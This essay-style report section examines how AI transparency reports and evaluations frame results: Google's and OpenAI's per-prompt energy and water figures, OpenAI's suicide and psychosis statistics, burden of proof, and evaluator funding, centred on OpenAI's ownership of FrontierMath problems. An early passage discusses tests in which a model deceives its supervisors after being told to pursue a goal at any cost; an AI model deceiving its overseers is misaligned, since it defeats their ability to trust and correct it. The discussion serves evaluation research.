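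A report that omits a subject should give the reason, because readers will interpret "we had no reliable test" differently from "we decided not to look". Outsiders can test a released model for bias, but only the developer knows how many people labelled the data and how much they were paid.

### The threat model behind a result

Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy* describes a "rabbit-duck problem", named after the drawing that can be seen as either animal. Suppose a model deceives its supervisors after a tester tells it to pursue a goal at any cost. Someone worried about models misbehaving unprompted can dismiss the result, because the tester practically told the model to deceive. But someone worried about users giving models careless or malicious instructions will see the prompt as part of the danger.

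A report can prevent much of this argument by specifying who is expected to write such a prompt outside the laboratory. Leicht would also like the most prominent tests to measure how likely a model is to misbehave, with an explanation of how much harm its help could add. He argues that the media and developers currently reward dramatic findings about what a model *can* do and show little interest in whether it does so in 1% or 50% of cases.

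### What Google counted in a Gemini prompt

The boundary and the unit matter most when a report produces a single memorable number. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) estimated that the median text prompt in Google's Gemini apps in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity, caused emissions equivalent to 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide, and consumed 0.26 millilitres of water, or about five drops.

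Google's team counted electricity use fairly broadly. It included 0.14 Wh for the AI chips, 0.06 Wh for the ordinary processors and memory, 0.02 Wh for idle machines, and 0.02 Wh for cooling and other overheads, for a total of 0.24 Wh. Counting only the chips, in the most efficient tenth of data centres, would have given 0.10 Wh. Google chose the less flattering figure and argued that other researchers should count the same things.

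Google's choices for carbon and water were more flattering. The grids that supply its data centres emitted an average of 345 grams per kilowatt-hour in 2024. Google subtracted 251 grams for the clean energy it buys, which left 94. Multiplying 0.24 Wh by this factor gives 0.023 grams, and Google added 0.010, mostly for making the hardware, for a total of about 0.03 grams. With the full 345 grams, the total would be about 0.09 grams, as AI Singapore's *Is Google's Reveal of Gemini's Impact Progress or Greenwashing?* (2025) also points out. Both methods are standard, but the lower total credits Google for its clean energy purchases, while the higher one reflects the power stations on the local grid.

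Google's water figure covers only cooling at the data centre, but power stations also use water. Masley defends Google in *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI and the environment*, but he also calculates the total with that water included. Using an American average of 4.52 litres per kilowatt-hour, he gets 1.62 millilitres, but he rounds the electricity up to 0.3 Wh. With Google's figure of 0.24 Wh, the total is about 1.3 millilitres, or 27 drops.

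| | Google's choice | Result | Another choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | All equipment that serves the prompt | 0.24 Wh | AI chips only, in the most efficient data centres | 0.10 Wh |
| Carbon | Credit for clean energy purchases | 0.03 g | Average of the local grids | 0.09 g |
| Water | Cooling at the data centre | 0.26 mL | Cooling plus power stations | about 1.3 mL |

Google then compared its water figure with an earlier estimate of up to 50 millilitres by Shaolei Ren of the University of California, Riverside, and others. Ren objected that Google had compared its onsite water use with his highest total, which included water used by power stations (summarised in Digital Watch's *Google claims Gemini uses less water and energy per text prompt*). PC Gamer took its headline from his comment, "They're just hiding the critical information."

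Masley concedes that this comparison was misleading, and notes that the average in Ren's paper for American data centres was 16.9 millilitres. Google's comparison implies that Gemini uses about 190 times less water than the earlier estimate. Comparing totals with totals and using the average reduces this to about 13 times, which is still a big difference, though the earlier estimate was for GPT-3, a much older model. Masley's complaint about the critics is also fair, because the article he was answering never gave a corrected figure, so its readers could easily have assumed that the truth was close to 50 millilitres.

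He adds that Google was not hiding anything, because the paper defines its water measure clearly. It does, but the abstract gives the figure of five drops without the definition, and the figure spread in that form. In November 2026, *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops of water* (Mukherjee, 2026) was still explaining what the figure leaves out.

The boundary also excludes users' devices, outside networks, data storage and training. *A full accounting of models' GPU use* reports that experiments during development consumed most of the resources for the Olmo 3 reasoning models. How much this would add to each prompt depends on how many prompts a model serves.

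### Medians and totals

Google's median is unusual. The team calculated the average electricity per prompt for each model behind the apps, ranked the models by that average, and took the figure for the model that served the middle prompt. It preferred this to the overall mean because a few very demanding prompts would raise the mean. The median is a sensible measure of a typical prompt, but multiplying it by the number of prompts doesn't give total electricity use.

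The median can also exaggerate change. Suppose an efficient model uses 0.2 Wh per prompt and a large one uses 2 Wh. If the efficient model's share of prompts rises from 45% to 55%, the median falls tenfold, from 2 to 0.2 Wh, although neither model has improved. The mean falls only from 1.19 to 1.01 Wh. Google reported that the median prompt's electricity use fell 33-fold in a year, mostly because of better models. Without the mean or each model's share of prompts, readers can't tell how much of this fall came from prompts shifting between models.

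Google reported the 33-fold fall again in its June 2026 environmental report, according to The Heart of Tech's *Google's Environmental Report Splits the AI Story in Two*. But its total electricity use rose from 31 to 43 terawatt-hours in a year. Joshi (2026) writes in *Google's exponential path to climate-wrecking digital bloat* that the increase almost certainly reflects the energy demands of generative AI.

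Even the emissions totals could be reported in opposite ways. In *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*, Brandt (2026) announced for Google that operational emissions had fallen by 2%, while Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reported record emissions. Both can be right, because operational emissions cover only the company's own activities and the energy it buys. ESG Today's *Google Cuts Operational Emissions, But Says Moonshot Climate Goals "Getting Harder"* explains that emissions elsewhere in Google's supply chain rose significantly, largely because it was building so much AI infrastructure.

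In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that an average ChatGPT query used 0.34 Wh and about 0.3 millilitres of water, without stating a boundary for either figure. Elsworth and colleagues objected that, without a method, nobody could compare these numbers with anything. OpenAI has since published a method in *Inference Water and Energy Use* (Chun, Donnelly and colleagues, 2026), which puts the median query at 0.33 Wh, with 0.002 millilitres of water used on site and 0.91 millilitres at power stations. The onsite figure is about 150 times lower than Altman's. He may have counted something else, or the data centres may have changed.

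Publishing the method lets readers at least attempt a comparison. OpenAI's median of 0.15 grams of carbon dioxide is five times Google's 0.03, but OpenAI estimated emissions from the regional grids. On that basis, Google's electricity would account for about 0.08 grams, making the gap less than twofold. OpenAI also included images, audio and coding requests, whereas Google counted only text.

Altman has also claimed that 38,000 ChatGPT queries use as much water as one almond. 24matins' *L'empreinte hydrique de ChatGPT pourrait être très différente selon les calculs* (2026) found the order of magnitude plausible but warned that the figure depends on what one counts. By OpenAI's own medians, 38,000 queries use 76 millilitres on site, or about 35 litres including water used by power stations.

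### Counting users in distress

A rate and a count can leave different impressions even when nobody disputes what counts as a case. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and called such conversations "extremely rare". TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) applied the rate to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, which gives 1.2 million people.

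The rate is better for comparing ChatGPT with another service, or with itself a year later, while the count is more useful for judging how much effort the problem deserves. OpenAI's post doesn't give the number of users, so readers had to find it elsewhere.

OpenAI also reported that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. This makes the problem look three times rarer than the figure for users does, even though only the message figure includes implicit signs. Someone in a crisis may also send many messages about other things, which lowers the rate. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users, or 560,000 people, show signs of possible psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some people belong to more than one group, so adding the figures together would count them more than once.

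The choice of a week matters too, because the weekly rate doesn't determine the total for a year. That total would be 1.2 million if the same people appeared every week, and 62 million if different people appeared every week. The true figure must be somewhere in between.

Detection errors can also distort the estimate. OpenAI explains in a footnote that when something is rare, even an accurate detector may flag more false cases than real ones. If its system wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, that would add about 800,000 people a week. The detector also misses some real cases. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially, but it doesn't publish the rate of false flags or missed cases, so the 1.2 million figure could be much too high or much too low.

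These figures count people in distress, many of whom may have received a good answer. Estimating harm requires knowing how often ChatGPT responded badly. OpenAI estimated that an update had reduced inadequate responses about suicide and self-harm by 65%, but did not give the rate before or after. If 10% of the 1.2 million people had been getting bad answers before the update, 42,000 a week still would be, but if the rate had been 1%, the number would be 4,200.

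OpenAI reported that its updated model met the company's standards in 92% of difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, compared with 27% for the previous version. For suicide and self-harm, the scores were 91% and 77%. But OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built its new mental-health tests around cases its existing models handled badly. This makes any new model look better by comparison. Suppose an old and a new model each fail 10% of cases, but never the same ones. On a test made up only of the old model's failures, the old model would score zero and the new one 100%.

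OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary conversations, but it doesn't warn that the selection may exaggerate the improvement. The estimate from real traffic is better evidence, and it also shows a large improvement. OpenAI wrote the standards for both measures itself, with advice from clinicians. Those clinicians agreed with one another about whether a response was desirable 71–77% of the time.

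### Who has to prove what

Suppose a tester asks a model for help with a weapon in 100 different ways and every attempt fails. This result would not be enough for critics who had to prove that the model is dangerous, or for a developer who had to prove that fewer than 1% of such attempts would succeed. If the true success rate were 3%, all 100 attempts would still fail about one time in 20. The developer would need roughly 300 attempts, all of them failures, to rule out a rate of 1% with the usual 95% confidence.

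*How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping AI Corporations*, an essay by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, accuses evaluators of letting companies carry on until someone shows that a particular model is dangerous, while charities and governments pay for the attempt. Leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction and disagree about almost everything else, so the essay argues that the burden should be on companies to show that their research won't kill everyone. It quotes the UK's AI Security Institute, which writes of its own evaluations that "the goal is not to designate any system as 'safe'". It also objects that tests before release come too late if the main danger arises during development. The author has a stake in the argument, since the essay ends by recommending ControlAI to funders.

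According to their own documents, as quoted in the essay, Apollo Research hopes that demonstrating dangerous behaviour will persuade decision-makers to regulate, and METR wants to develop methods that can determine whether a system poses a catastrophic risk. On this view, evaluators test systems to build the case for a stricter rule.

Readers of the essay made the argument more directly in the comments. One pointed out that legislators decide who bears the burden of proof, and that until they act, people who want AI regulated have to persuade them. This reader compared AI with medicines in the United States, where companies could once sell almost anything. Since 1962 manufacturers have had to prove that a drug is safe and effective, but Congress imposed that requirement after a public scandal and decades of weaker rules. Another reader thought a law requiring tests would be easier to pass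 if competent testers already existed.

These replies are convincing about where the burden comes from, but less so about the effect of publishing worrying results that change nothing. Leicht fears that everyone will get used to ignoring such results. If a model is released despite alarming tests and causes no obvious damage, opponents of regulation can cite it the next time evaluators raise an alarm. He suggests attaching a recommendation to the results, from "don't release this at all" to "release this with no limitations", and stating whether the worry is about this model or its successors. He recognises that evaluators may feel this goes beyond their mandate, and says that another body could do it.

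An evaluator can't impose a burden of proof that the law doesn't, but it can decide how to word a negative result. Writing "We found no dangerous ability" encourages readers to assume that the model is safe. The evaluator can avoid this by writing "We failed in 100 attempts, which is consistent with a success rate of up to 3%."

### Stating assumptions and matching claims to tests

The simplest proposal is that developers state and justify their assumptions. Elsworth and colleagues do this fairly well. They leave out networks within data centres because they estimate that these use very little energy, and users' devices because Google doesn't control them. Readers can infer from the first reason that the omission hardly affects the result, but they can't infer this from the second, since a phone uses the same amount of electricity whoever controls it.

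In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) want readers to check each claim against what the developer tested. Readers first ask whether the claim is about something directly measurable, such as accuracy in arithmetic, or something abstract, such as intelligence. They then write down the exact claim and ask whether the evidence supports it. For this last step, they consider construct validity, whether the test covers all the relevant cases, whether it agrees with established measures, whether it holds up in other settings, and what happens when people act on the score.

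Salaudeen and colleagues use the example of GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions that experts with PhDs answer correctly only 65% of the time. A high score is good evidence that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It is weaker evidence about other sciences or open-ended questions, and it gives little support to a claim of general graduate-level reasoning. Salaudeen and colleagues would require developers to state and justify their claims in this way before anyone uses a system in a critical field such as healthcare.

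Google Cloud described its Gemini figures as "the most complete view of AI's overall footprint". That claim is much too broad, because the figures cover only the footprint of answering text prompts in one company's apps and exclude training.

Another proposal borrows from the social sciences, where some researchers describe their own background and commitments so that readers can consider how these shaped the work. In a transparency report, such a statement would cover who decided which harms to test for and whom they consulted. Reuel and colleagues offer some support for this, warning that tests designed without the people affected may simply reproduce the researchers' assumptions, as when a test for gender bias includes only men and women. They also disclose that some co-authors had worked on models or evaluations in the study, and that everyone's work went through the same scoring procedure.

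Such statements could become a formality. Reuel and colleagues worry that drawing attention to gaps in reporting may encourage superficial compliance, and every system card could end up with a paragraph about the value of diverse perspectives. Statements are more useful when readers can check or use them. Because Google published the figure of 345 grams, anyone can recalculate the carbon footprint. OpenAI's footnote about false positives is honest, but it doesn't give the error rates readers would need to correct the estimate. Statements of standpoint are the hardest to use, since nobody can rerun a study with different authors. They are useful mainly when they point to a particular decision that readers can then examine.

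No report can list every framing its developer rejected, system cards are already long, and extra requirements would burden small developers most. A developer can therefore limit itself to the alternatives that others in the field already use or that would reverse its conclusion. Google knew about both of the main alternatives, because its paper gives the emissions of the local grids and cites research that counts water used at power stations. It could have covered them with two more lines in its table of results. Outsiders will always have to raise the alternatives that nobody at the company thought of, and they can work out the consequences only if the developer has published enough of the underlying data.

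## Disclosing who paid for evaluations

If readers know who paid for an evaluation, and on what terms, they know which results to examine more closely. But they can't correct a result for the influence of money the way they can redo Google's carbon calculation. For example, if a developer pays for a new mathematics test but not for a privacy test, there is no privacy score to recalculate.

Developers usually pay for their own tests. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces every evaluation cited in 75 system cards to the organisation behind it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. The other 166 or so came from a small number of outside organisations that recur across developers' cards, and some of this outside work depends on money from the developers being evaluated. The funding comes from a small set of foundations, companies and governments,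 and is significantly more concentrated than chance would predict.

A result above chance is weak evidence, because few funders take an interest in such a specialised field. More seriously, the study could map only the ties that evaluators and funders disclose. An evaluator with a secret contract looks the same as one with none, so developers may pay for more outside work than the map shows.

### How money reaches an evaluation

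The simplest way for funding to influence an evaluation is through a fee. Even if the contract leaves the evaluator free to publish anything, it may lose the next contract if its report is harsh. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, warn that many evaluators are small and could easily come to depend on one client. Their example is Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud.

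A developer can also commission a benchmark's questions, not just a test of one model. This can affect the results of every model tested on the benchmark. If only that developer can see the questions, its scores aren't comparable with its rivals', even if the grading is honest.

Many evaluators receive credits, which let them use a developer's models or a cloud company's computers for free. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) treat a charitable grant as under the evaluator's control while it lasts, but credits as only partly under its control, because the provider can withdraw them. In 12 African evaluation projects, they found that teams that designed a test but did not control the computers, funds and model access it needed were at most partly independent. This follows partly from their definition, which requires an independent evaluator to be able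 to run and repeat its own tests. Still, an evaluator that loses a grant can look for another funder, while only the developer can provide access to an unreleased model.

Academics use the same credits, and some also receive research grants from developers. Their university salaries make them less dependent on any one project than a small nonprofit is. But Adan and colleagues cite Meredith Whittaker's argument that researchers who rely on a company's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might lose them access, even if nobody censors them.

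Developers' employees donate their own money to evaluators. Many of these employees own shares in their company, so they could gain from a favourable report on its models or a damaging one on a rival's, even if the company has no say in the donation.

Foundations can have similar ties through their donors. Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the philanthropic organization of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to the newsletter essay *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, the two have provided about $336 million for AI safety research since 2017, or 30–40% of all tracked funding. Moskovitz also invested early in Anthropic, in a 2021 funding round led by Jaan Tallinn, another major donor to AI safety. None of this shows that either man has influenced a result, but readers can't tell from a foundation's name alone whether the person who funds it profits when a particular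 developer does well.

Governments can develop evaluations themselves, hire contractors or give grants to third parties. The Oxford Martin School's *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* compares these options with leaving the work to AI companies, which have a conflict of interest when they assess their own models. Public money avoids that conflict, but a government may want its country's AI industry to look good.

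### What OpenAI bought with FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, announced FrontierMath, a set of new, unpublished mathematics problems, in November 2024. Leading models could solve fewer than 2% of them. Epoch had the contributing mathematicians sign confidentiality agreements and told them not to email the problems or put them in online editors.

On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved just over 25% of the benchmark's problems. The same day, Epoch updated its paper on the benchmark to thank OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". The four earlier versions had not mentioned OpenAI.

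A month later, a contractor on the project complained in a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that many contributors still didn't know about this. The contractor also passed on a rumour that OpenAI had the problems and answers. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, apologised in the comments. He confirmed that OpenAI had "a large fraction" of the problems and solutions, and wrote that there was a verbal agreement not to train models on them.

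Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI also had the solutions, except for a set of 50 problems for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions or answers with anyone else.

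Epoch gave two slightly different explanations for the secrecy. Besiroglu wrote that the contract "specifically prevented" Epoch from disclosing who the funder was. Epoch later said that it needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly, requested permission before the November announcement, and received it only ahead of the o3 launch. But the contract had never stopped Epoch from telling contributors that an AI company was paying. In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), its director, Jaime Sevilla, admitted that it had told only those who explicitly asked. The contract therefore doesn't explain why so many of the mathematicians didn't know.

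The 50 held-out problems were supposed to let Epoch check OpenAI's results. Besiroglu described them as if they already existed, but Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote that his team was still developing them and had not yet verified the 25% score. Glazer believed the score was genuine.

When Meyer (2025) asked in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* whether OpenAI had used its access in training o3, the company had not yet responded. Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, then wrote on Twitter that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all". His statement goes further than the verbal agreement, which covered only training. Several LessWrong readers pointed out that a developer with the answers can score many experimental models and keep the changes that raise the score, without training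 on any of the problems.

Others on the forum wanted the promise in writing. One contributor replied that this would be little comfort, because nobody outside OpenAI could check whether the company kept it. Another reader thought breaking a written promise would at least carry a greater legal risk. Some were angry because they suspected that contributors had believed they were helping to warn the world about dangerous AI, and had instead given a developer a target. On this view, Epoch owed disclosure to the people who wrote the test as well as to those who read its results.

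### What the held-out problems can reveal

If OpenAI's models benefited from its access to FrontierMath problems, they should do worse on the held-out ones. Epoch AI published this comparison in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate problems, while Tier 4, added later, is at research level.

| Model and problems | Solved where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved where it does not |
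|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% (5 of 28) | 50% (10 of 20) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

Epoch found neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences statistically significant. GPT-5.2 Pro's gap is harder to attribute to chance. If the two groups of problems were equally difficult, Fisher's exact test gives a probability of about 3% for a gap at least that unlikely. But GPT-5.2 Pro scored higher on the held-out problems, which is the opposite of what cheating would produce. The held-out Tier 4 problems may be easier, which could hide an advantage on the others.

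A comparison with a rival's model would help, because the rival has no access to either group of problems. If the rival's model scored 40 points higher on the held-out problems than on the others, and OpenAI's scored only 30 points higher, this would suggest that access had helped OpenAI's model. With so few problems, though, the evidence would be weak.

OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on Tier 4. If that score includes the held-out problems, the model must have solved nearly all of them without OpenAI having the solutions, which would leave little reason to dispute the result.

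Errors in the problems were a bigger flaw in the benchmark, and were unrelated to cheating. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a June 2026 update corrected 135 problems and removed 12 more, so 42% of the original 350 had errors. Outsiders had little chance of finding these errors earlier, because Epoch had published only 12 problems and couldn't freely share the ones OpenAI owned.

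### What Epoch changed

In June 2025, Epoch AI conceded that OpenAI's exclusive access had reduced confidence in the FrontierMath results of OpenAI's models. It promised to keep ownership of future benchmarks, offer all AI companies access on fair terms, and disclose each benchmark's funders both to every contributor and at release.

A year later Epoch AI released FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of unsolved problems. Its *About FrontierMath* states that Epoch is the sole owner and that anyone can buy the verifiers, the programs that check whether a solution is correct. At the launch in July 2026, OpenAI was the only buyer. Selling verifiers is less risky than selling answers, since nobody has the answers. But a company with a verifier can make thousands of attempts and find out immediately if one succeeds, which its rivals can't do unless they also buy the verifier.

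### What a useful entry contains

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* discloses the funding in one sentence: "This project is supported by OpenAI." Readers learn that there is a tie, but not which scores it might affect. The post on GPT-5.4 is much more useful because it states that OpenAI has all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, with solutions to 237 of them, and 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, with solutions to all 28.

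The disclosure also has to appear where people read the score. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Advancing science and math with GPT‑5.2* announced a record 40.3% on FrontierMath. It described the tool and reasoning setting the model used, but did not mention that OpenAI had paid for the problems and owned them.

A good entry for an evaluation would give:

- *The payer*, and for a foundation or fund, where its money comes from.
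- *The amount*, or the share of the evaluator's revenue. A fee of $100,000 matters little to an organisation with an income of $20 million, but a great deal to one with $300,000.
- *The conditions*: who chose the test, and whether the payer could see, delay or block the results.
- *The data rights*: who owns the questions and answers, who can see them, and what they may do with them.

Much of this information fits in a sentence or two. For example, Founders Pledge, a charity, discloses that it granted the EvalEval Coalition, a research group, $63,000 for a public dashboard of evaluation results. For tests that need more explanation, *Audit Cards* (2025) offers a template whose sections cover, among other things, the auditor's identity, access to resources and review process. Developers could add this information to their existing system cards.

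When a disclosure leaves out the amount paid, people guess at it. One LessWrong reader used Epoch's job advertisements to estimate that FrontierMath cost between $400,000 and $2 million, assuming about 1,000 problems. OpenAI had commissioned only 300, so the true figure could be much lower.

### How evaluators handle developers' money

Calling an evaluator "independent" conveys none of this. Adan and colleagues use the word for evaluators who can exercise their own judgement and publish without undue influence from developers or infrastructure providers. Evaluators who would all describe themselves this way have very different finances.

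The *Independence and Transparency Policy* of Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, is unusually specific. Transluce got 6% of its 2025 revenue from OpenAI employees and 32% from Anthropic employees, all as unrestricted donations. It received nothing from the companies themselves. It may accept fees for evaluations but had carried out no paid ones by November 2026, and it promises to disclose any that it does. It also discloses funding from the immediate competitors of a developer it evaluates, which matters because a donor at Anthropic, for example, might welcome unfavorable findings about OpenAI.

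In these percentages, Transluce counts donors as employees only if they worked for a developer when they gave the money. The percentages would therefore exclude someone who left Anthropic with a large shareholding and donated the following week, although their financial interest would be the same.

AVERI, an auditing institute that former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, is stricter about cash. TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026) reported that it would accept credits from developers but no money. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* adds that AVERI also refuses money from developers' executives, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the companies giving it credits. When someone asked on X whether Google had paid for AVERI's test of a Gemini model, Brundage replied that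 AVERI had taken no compensation for the work and pointed to this policy, so readers could also find out about Google's credits.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, takes the opposite approach. It explains in *We are committed to transparency* that it charges developers to avoid subsidising private companies. Epoch gives the same reason for charging at least as much as industry consultants do. Charging developers answers the complaint that charities are paying for work that benefits rich companies, but it also makes the evaluator more dependent on its customers.

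| Evaluator | Money and credits from developers | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Transluce | May accept fees and credits; no paid evaluations so far | Share of revenue from developers and their employees |
| AVERI | Refuses cash, accepts credits | Names of the companies giving credits |
| METR | As of 2025, no payment for evaluations, but free model access and credits | Its main funders |
| Epoch AI | Accepts paid work | Amounts of larger donations; names of clients, without amounts |
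| FAR.AI | Charges for its services | Tax filings |

The donations with stated amounts in Epoch AI's *Funders* add up to about $50 million since 2022, and roughly 96% of this came from Coefficient Giving. Tallinn gave another $600,000. The page also lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic as clients but doesn't give the value of their contracts, so readers can't tell how much of Epoch's income comes from developers. Epoch also discloses that it invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, whereas Transluce's policy forbids it from holding shares in AI developers.

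### Whether the payer affects the result

Medicine has the best evidence on how funding relates to research findings. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues, combined studies that compared drug and medical device research by source of funding. Industry-sponsored studies reported favourable results on effectiveness 27% more often than other studies, and favourable overall conclusions 34% more often.

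Standard measures of study quality did not explain the difference. Industry's studies did at least as well on these measures, and were better at keeping participants and researchers unaware of who got which treatment. Lundh and colleagues suspect that less visible choices contributed, such as comparing a drug with a weak alternative or not publishing disappointing trials. Companies may also be good at picking treatments that work, which would produce favourable results without any bias.

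AI evaluators make the same sorts of choices when they pick a baseline or decide which results to report. But the direction of any bias is less predictable than in medicine. A developer that pays for a mathematics benchmark probably wants a high score. One that pays for a weapons test may want a low score so that it can release the model. A foundation worried about AI risk may be more interested in alarming results. Nobody has yet assembled comparable evidence on whether sponsored AI evaluations produce different results from others.

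### Whether disclosure helps

Disclosing a conflict of interest can make an adviser's advice worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore showed this with an experiment in their 2005 paper, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Some participants estimated the value of the coins in a jar, which they saw only briefly and from a distance. They got advice from others who could examine the jar closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others earned more if it was high.

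Advisers paid for accuracy suggested $16.48 on average. Those paid for high estimates suggested $20.16 if their conflict of interest was secret and $24.16 if it was disclosed to the estimators. Estimators who knew about the conflict trusted the advice less, and their estimates were $6.02 below it, compared with $3.35 for those who didn't know. But disclosure raised the advice by $4.00 and the discount by only $2.67, so the average estimate rose from $16.81 to $18.14 and the estimators were worse off.

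The researchers suggest that advisers exaggerated because they expected people to discount their advice, and that they felt freer to mislead people who had been warned. In later experiments, published in 2011, the researchers again found that disclosure could increase bias. Ismayilov and Potters did not find this in their 2013 experiment, reported in *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps*.

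Disclosure works better when advisers can avoid the conflict. Sah and Loewenstein found in *Nothing to Declare* (2014) that advisers who had to disclose a conflict were more likely to avoid it, and then gave better advice. Similarly, Epoch decided to keep ownership of its next benchmark after the FrontierMath terms became public.

Readers may also overreact to disclosed funding. In a 2012 experiment by Kesselheim and colleagues, doctors read summaries of invented drug trials. The odds that they would prescribe a drug were about half as high when a company had funded the trial as when the US National Institutes of Health had. The doctors marked down rigorous trials as well as weak ones. Readers could likewise discount an honest evaluator's work because a developer paid for it, which could give an advantage to evaluators whose funding is hidden.

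The advisers in the coin experiment gave a single number that nobody could check, but AI evaluators can publish their methods, their results for each question and the terms of their contracts. Funding disclosure is therefore most useful when readers can also see the evidence that the funding might have influenced. Readers who know only that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath have to guess how much to discount its scores. If they also have the held-out results, they can look for an effect of the funding.

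### Pooled and public funding

Koivula and Tlaie propose removing the conflict of interest instead. They want leading developers to pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. Based on company budgets of $19 billion to $100 billion, they estimate that each developer would pay about $10–50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the evaluators and pay them. Evaluators would have to rotate between companies and could report attempts at interference through a protected channel.

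Brundage supports the same principle, that "auditees can pay but not select". Illinois's new AI law does not adopt it. As *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes, the law requires large developers to "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance, which leaves them to hire their own auditors.

An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests that who pays an auditor matters. Factories there chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. For a random group of factories, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. They reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) that these auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit. The factories then reduced their pollution. The researchers made several changes at once, so it is unclear how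 much of the improvement came from the central pool.

A pooled fund makes evaluators less dependent on any single developer, but they still depend on the industry for money. Even developers that compete with each other could all prefer lenient evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, should convene the founding members and provide the initial funding. That would get the fund started quickly, but it would give the companies influence over its rules.

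There is also an argument for public money to develop the tests themselves. In Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, a benchmark's value to society is V(B), where B measures how well it distinguishes between models. Spending I on the benchmark improves B at a cost C(I). Society should keep spending until

V′(B) · ∂B/∂I = C′(I),

which means until another dollar of spending brings only a dollar of benefit. A private benchmark maker receives only a fraction α of the benefit, so it stops when

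α · V′(B) · ∂B/∂I = C′(I).

Since α is less than 1, the maker spends too little. If the benefit grows with the square root of spending, for example, a maker that receives half the benefit will spend only a quarter of the ideal amount. This conclusion follows from the assumptions and is not an empirical finding. The paper's data on the scarcity of expert question-writers come from micro1, a company that supplies experts and would gain from more spending on them.

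FrontierMath's history fits the argument fairly well. Epoch AI approached several potential funders before OpenAI funded the benchmark. A public fund could have paid for the same problems without giving one developer ownership of them.

Either kind of fund would have few evaluators to choose from. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) names METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular as examples of the small number of specialised private evaluators, many of which concentrate on particular risks. Rotating so few evaluators between companies would be hard, and they could all come to depend on the fund as their main customer.

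## Disclosing affiliations and the terms of outside evaluations

Few people can test the most advanced models, so evaluators and developers often hire from the same small group. An evaluator that takes no money from a developer may still employ the developer's former staff, or need the developer's permission to test the next model. Readers therefore need to know about the people who did the work, including their past and prospective jobs, shares, relatives and board seats. Readers also need to know who chose the evaluator, what it could see and for how long, what it had to keep secret, and whether the developer could edit or block its report.

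### How personal ties can shift a finding

A tester who used to work for the developer may have friends there, and may have helped design the safeguards she is testing. She probably shares some of the developer's assumptions without noticing. If she left after a quarrel, she may be too harsh. But she also knows the company's weak points better than a stranger would, which can make her a better tester.

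A possible future job is more worrying than a past one, because the evaluator can still lose it by writing a harsh report. Shares create a similar incentive. If an evaluator owns $500,000 of a developer's shares and a damaging finding would cut their price by 10%, publishing it would cost him $50,000. The incentive is much the same if his wife owns them. Family ties can also matter when no money is involved, since most people would be reluctant to report that their brother's safety team had failed.

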